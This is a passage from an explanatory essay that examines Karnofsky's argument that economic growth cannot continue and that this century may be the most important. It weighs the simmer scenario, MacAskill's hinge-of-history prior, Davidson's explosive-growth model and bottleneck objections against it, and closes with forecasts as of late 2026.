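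On this account, explosion is "right on trend" only if something again turns extra output into extra minds, as Karnofsky thinks AI might. Otherwise the same theory predicts something closer to stagnation. The world economy's percentage growth rate is not rising at the moment, though the world still adds more dollars of output each year than it did in 1960. Roodman thinks the slowdown could be permanent or a pause of a century or so, and we can't yet tell which from the data.

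### The simmer scenario

Growth could also slow a great deal without stopping. *This Can Go On, Pt. 1*, a critic's post on the Progress Forum, calls this the simmer scenario. The critic agrees with Karnofsky that 2% growth for another 8,200 years isn't feasible. But if growth fell to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year, it could last for about 25,000 years, until people reached the nearest other galaxy. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as civilization could spread through space. The critic considers this future plausible but doesn't claim it is the most likely one.

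How fast the economy could grow depends on how much matter it takes to support an economy as large as today's. The critic's published rates seem to assume about 10^56 atoms, which is close to Hanson's figure of 10^57 for the solar system. With Karnofsky's 10^70 atoms for the galaxy, they are higher:

| Matter needed per present-day world economy | Published rate | Rate with 10^70 atoms |
|---|---|---|
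| One atom | over 0.5% | 0.65% |
| One human body (10^28 atoms) | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| All human bodies (10^38 atoms) | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| The whole Earth (10^50 atoms) | 0.06% | 0.18% |

The correction helps the critic, but another one works against the scenario. The galaxy is too wide for anyone to gather all its atoms in 25,000 years. If gathering them took 75,000 years, the highest rate in the table would fall from 0.65% to about 0.21%, which is still about four times the average rate before 1820.

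Whether the simmer scenario is a fourth future depends on which of Karnofsky's definitions of stagnation we use. His summary describes stagnation as growth that "slows or ends", which includes the scenario. His fuller definition, in which the economy reaches its maximum size, excludes it because the economy would still double every 350 years. Karnofsky and the critic agree that 2% growth can't go on, and for that claim the scenario is a mild form of stagnation.

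They disagree more about what slow growth would mean for lock-in, a state in which a civilization's values or power structure become fixed for a very long time. The critic guesses that 2% growth brings a technology as important as the computer about every 50 years. At 0.2%, one would arrive every 500 years, or 50 in 25,000 years. The printing press alone led to wars, revolutions and new religions, so the critic finds it implausible that any civilization could stay fixed through 50 such upheavals. A powerful AI might impose lock-in despite them, but the critic answers that an AI able to do that could also raise growth far above 0.5%, and growth that fast would count as an explosion.

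The weak point is the assumption that growth always brings new technology. In the last row of the table, people never learn to get more out of an atom than they do now. They only make the rest of the galaxy as productive as the Earth, and that alone gives growth of 0.18% a year, almost the bottom of the critic's range. A rigid empire that built the same cities on one planet after another could grow that fast without changing. New technologies needn't loosen a regime's hold either, since the people in charge can use them too. Steady growth of 0.2% would make lock-in less likely if it came from invention, but we can't tell from the growth rate whether it does.

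## Does the argument single out this century?

If 2% growth can last at most another 8,200 years, it could end in any of the next 82 centuries. If each century were equally likely, the chance that growth ends in the next hundred years would be 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. This is only an illustration, since there is no physical reason for the chances to be equal, but it shows how little anyone can infer about the present from the limit alone.

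The short history of growth is better evidence that a change is near. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first failure after n successes as 1/(n + 2). Growth of a few percent a year has lasted about two centuries, so the rule gives a 1 in 4 chance that it ends in the next one. Counting in decades gives about 32%. Neither estimate depends on the number of atoms in the galaxy. But growth could end by sinking to 1% a year and staying there, and few people would call that the most important event in history. For this century to stand out from the other 81, there would have to be a catastrophe, another acceleration in growth, or a change in how the economy works because of AI.

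A common reaction to the essay was that the problem could wait a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that far more people will live over the coming billions of years than in the next few generations, so he looks for anything people do now that might affect them all. He also imagines an observer who is billions of years old, to whom 200 years of growth that might last another few thousand is "the blink of an eye". That is a good reason to find the modern era strange, but it doesn't help in choosing between centuries, because an observer on that timescale could hardly tell the twenty-first century from the ninetieth.

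### Two meanings of "most important"

Karnofsky's series gives the phrase "most important century" two meanings. In the first, humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events this century, which makes it their best chance to influence what comes after. In the second, which is less likely but has higher stakes, whatever becomes the main force (perhaps digital people, or AI with its own goals) goes on to fill the galaxy with stable civilizations whose values stay locked in for billions of years.

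He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance of the first outcome soon afterwards, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance of the second. These estimates multiply to 33% for the first outcome and 17% for the second, which he loosely summarizes as 15–30%. None of the three estimates comes from the limit on growth, so someone who rejected *This Can't Go On* completely could still accept them all.

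A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Karnofsky never gives a criterion for comparing centuries, and instead uses his description of what might happen in this one as both the definition of importance and the evidence for it. The objection is fair to the first meaning, since an earlier or later century could matter more by some other standard. It is less fair to the second, because values can become fixed for billions of years only once, and if that happened in this century, people in later ones would have little left to decide.

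The arrival of transformative AI wouldn't be enough to show that this century is the most important in either sense. As a commenter on the series pointed out, several more changes as big as the industrial revolution might follow transformative AI before a stable galactic civilization exists. This century would then be one of several candidates.

### How unlikely is the claim to begin with?

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, does choose a criterion. He measures the influence of a time by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time rather than investing them. He then asks how likely it is that people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, and we treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone, the chance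 is 1 in 100 million. The chance is far lower if humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy.

Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a randomized trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, that ratio is about 3. The evidence that this century is pivotal consists mostly of informal arguments, and MacAskill thinks anyone who seems to be living at the hinge of history has probably made a mistake.

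He nevertheless accepts that growth can't continue at its present rate and calls this the strongest argument on the other side. When technology advances quickly, people work through the possible inventions faster and are more likely to come upon one that decides the future. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is a period of unusually fast growth, he says, there should be at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But he sees no reason to prefer this century to others in the next few millennia, and 10% spread evenly over 100 centuries is only 0.1% each.

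MacAskill also thinks influence has grown over time because knowledge has. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on improving the distant future. If people in 2400 know as much more than we do as we know than that European did, we should leave our money to them.

Karnofsky also arrives at 0.1% in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He assumes a 10% chance that people will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilization within 10,000 years, and divides it among the centuries. He acknowledges that his own estimate is about a hundred times higher, so "there's still a burden of proof". To get from 0.1% to between 15% and 30%, he needs evidence that multiplies the odds by roughly 180 to 430. Even if the most important century were certain to be one of the 82 that could have fast growth, he would start from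 1.2% and still need to multiply the odds by 14 to 35.

The starting point also depends on how long humanity lasts. One calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum assumes a 10% chance of extinction this century and that humanity otherwise survives for exactly 1,000 centuries. If this century is the last, it is also the most important of those remaining, so its overall chance of being the most important is about 10.1%. Without the risk of early extinction, that chance would be 0.1%. Collapse can therefore single out a century even without AI. But the 10% has to come from evidence about particular dangers, which the record of economic growth doesn't provide.

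The critic of Karnofsky's series noticed a related gap. Karnofsky observes that growth is unusually fast but never argues that a fast-growing century is more likely than a slow one to produce transformative AI. MacAskill's point about inventions could fill this gap, but only if growth doesn't stay steady. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about 2.9 times every century, so if a decisive invention is equally likely to arrive in each doubling, it is equally likely to arrive in each century. If growth fell to 0.2% after 2100, each later century would contain only a tenth as many doublings, and this century would stand out, though far less than it would if growth exploded.

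Karnofsky relies less on the growth record than his critics sometimes suppose. In an email published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he describes several of his arguments as "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". One of these is a study by Davidson that estimates the probability of human-level AI by a given date, using little more than how long and how hard people have tried to build it. Its central estimates are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Because serious efforts began only in 1956 and the resources behind them have grown quickly, the coming decades will account for a large share of all the effort made by the time they end.

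Getting from 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds only requires multiplying the odds by 8. The burden looks much lighter here because Davidson asks when a technology will arrive, without comparing this century to every other. Karnofsky still has to argue that AI would lead to a change that no later century could match.

### How AI could restart the acceleration

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains the long acceleration with an example in which every 100 new ideas, such as better farming techniques, allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to come up with the first 100. The next 100 take 1,000 years because more people are thinking, and the 100 after that take 300. Davidson dates the end of this feedback to about 1880, when birth rates in richer countries began to fall.

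If AI could do research as well as humans, new ideas would again produce more minds. Some ideas would improve computer chips, and others would let more AI systems run on the same chips. The extra wealth from these ideas would pay for more chips and AI systems. Anyone with enough hardware could copy an AI researcher, while a human researcher takes over twenty years to train.

A similar change would happen in ordinary production. Davidson imagines giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would benefit most. They would produce more, and so would the next billion recipients, but after 10 billion laptops another billion would make little difference because nobody would be left to use them. If AI systems could use the laptops, the shortage of workers would no longer matter.

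Economists can express this with a model in which output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines, including AI systems, and A is how much each unit of K produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows by sA − δ a year. Suppose people invest a quarter of output, a machine produces a third of its value each year, and 5% of machines wear out. Growth is then 3.3%. If better technology doubles A, growth rises to 11.7%, and if A quadruples, to 28%. If the model included human workers, growth would fall back as machines became too numerous for the available workers.

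Davidson defines explosive growth as 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. He gives it at least a 10% chance this century, based on a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough and a more than one in three chance that it then causes explosive growth. He also gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the economy will take about 50 years to double. For growth to explode, AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including advanced research, starting businesses, and running factories, because any essential task that still needed humans could hold back the rest.

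An economy growing by 100% a year would reach Karnofsky's atoms ceiling in about 234 years. At 30% a year, it would take roughly 620 years. To reach the ceiling by 2100, the economy would have to double about every four months from now on, and even then nobody could collect the atoms in time. Explosive growth would therefore make this century stand out as the time when growth changed course, but the physical limit would probably still be centuries away.

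### Bottlenecks

Vinding considers recent growth strong evidence against Roodman's projection. If human thinking is the main bottleneck to progress, AI that thinks better than people would set off explosive growth. Vinding favors the view that thinking is only one bottleneck among many. Progress also depends on scientific instruments, mines, factories and sources of energy, which all improve together, so growth would continue roughly on trend even after AI surpasses people at every mental task. He notes that human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, and that some groups then may have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average. He concludes that better tools and culture must explain most of the growth since.

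The comparison of brains counts against the view that growth depends on how clever each individual is, but not against Davidson's mechanism, which depends on the number of minds. The population grew by a factor of thousands over the same period. Vinding's point about factories and energy is harder to answer, because an AI system could design a new power station in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to build it.

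An economist who reviewed Davidson's report raised a different objection, based on what people want to buy. In a simple example, people always want equal numbers of refrigerators and haircuts, and each takes an hour of work, so a pair takes two hours. If productivity in refrigerator factories doubles, the pair takes an hour and a half, and total output rises by 33%. The next doubling adds 20%, and the one after that 11%. However productive the factories become, the pair will always take more than an hour, so output can never quite double. Refrigerators also become so cheap that they make up a tiny share of spending, and the economy's growth rate falls towards that of haircuts.

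Something similar happened with agriculture, which once made up about half of economic output in what are now rich countries. One combine harvester in Illinois has since harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming now accounts for only a couple of percent of output. The computing power a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year without making the American economy grow faster. The reviewer added that people might respond to soaring productivity by working less. He put the chance of explosive growth at perhaps 20% for productivity and about zero for world output, even if AI could replace humans in every task.

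However, in the exchange that followed, he made concessions that are hard to reconcile with zero. He granted that most people are still poor enough to want much more of almost everything, and that people may always want better health. He was sure that productivity would eventually reach a maximum, but allowed that the maximum might be 100 or 1,000 times the present level. At 30% a year, an economy takes about 18 years to grow a hundredfold and 26 to grow a thousandfold. His objection is therefore stronger against explosive growth that lasts for centuries than against a few decades of it.

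Others have answered that the slow sectors don't need to improve as fast as the rest, only fast enough. Robots that could give a good haircut would remove the bottleneck in the example, unless customers insisted on a human barber. Even if measured output stalled, AI could still transform science, warfare and politics. Under both of Karnofsky's meanings of "most important", those changes would matter more than GDP.

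### Where the question stands in late 2026

In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These forecasts were close to the main estimates available at the time. According to Cold Takes, a survey of AI researchers implied about 20%, 50% and 70% for the same dates, although some differently worded questions produced much later dates. The other main source, a method called biological anchors, estimates when people will be able to afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do. It gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

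None of these dates has passed, but AI has advanced quickly since 2021, when Karnofsky gave voice recognition, translation and search as examples of tasks where AI was already useful. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, which is the beginning of the feedback Davidson describes. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, a position that is harder to defend now.

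He was cautious about 2036 partly because economic growth should speed up as an explosion approaches, and it wasn't speeding up. It still isn't, even though AI is now far more capable. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate about AI and explosive growth, observed that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. The absence of an upturn so far is therefore weak evidence about how much AI will change the world, and better evidence that a technology can be transformative without making the economy grow faster. However, AI might replace researchers, which electricity and computers didn't do.

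Economic theory leaves a wide range of outcomes open. One economist, who reviewed the literature and returned to the question five years later, thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year. That is about the fastest rate that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer ones. At the other extreme, Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes models in which automation raises the economy's potential output but lowers its actual output. In one of them, wages collapse, workers save less, and the stock of capital shrinks, leaving later generations poorer. Models like these show which conditions lead to which outcome, but not how likely those conditions are.

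Some researchers expect the speed at which people and organizations adapt to matter more than how quickly AI improves. AI could keep advancing rapidly, and even automate much of AI research, while remaining far better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. Fast progress in mathematics and software, which have many checkable answers, may not help much in predicting how soon AI could do most jobs, because work such as running a company or a hospital has fewer.

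If these researchers are right, an explosion is unlikely in the next few years, but not necessarily in the rest of the century. According to Davidson, electrifying factories and homes in Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950. If AI took another 70 years to spread as widely, it would still do so before 2100.
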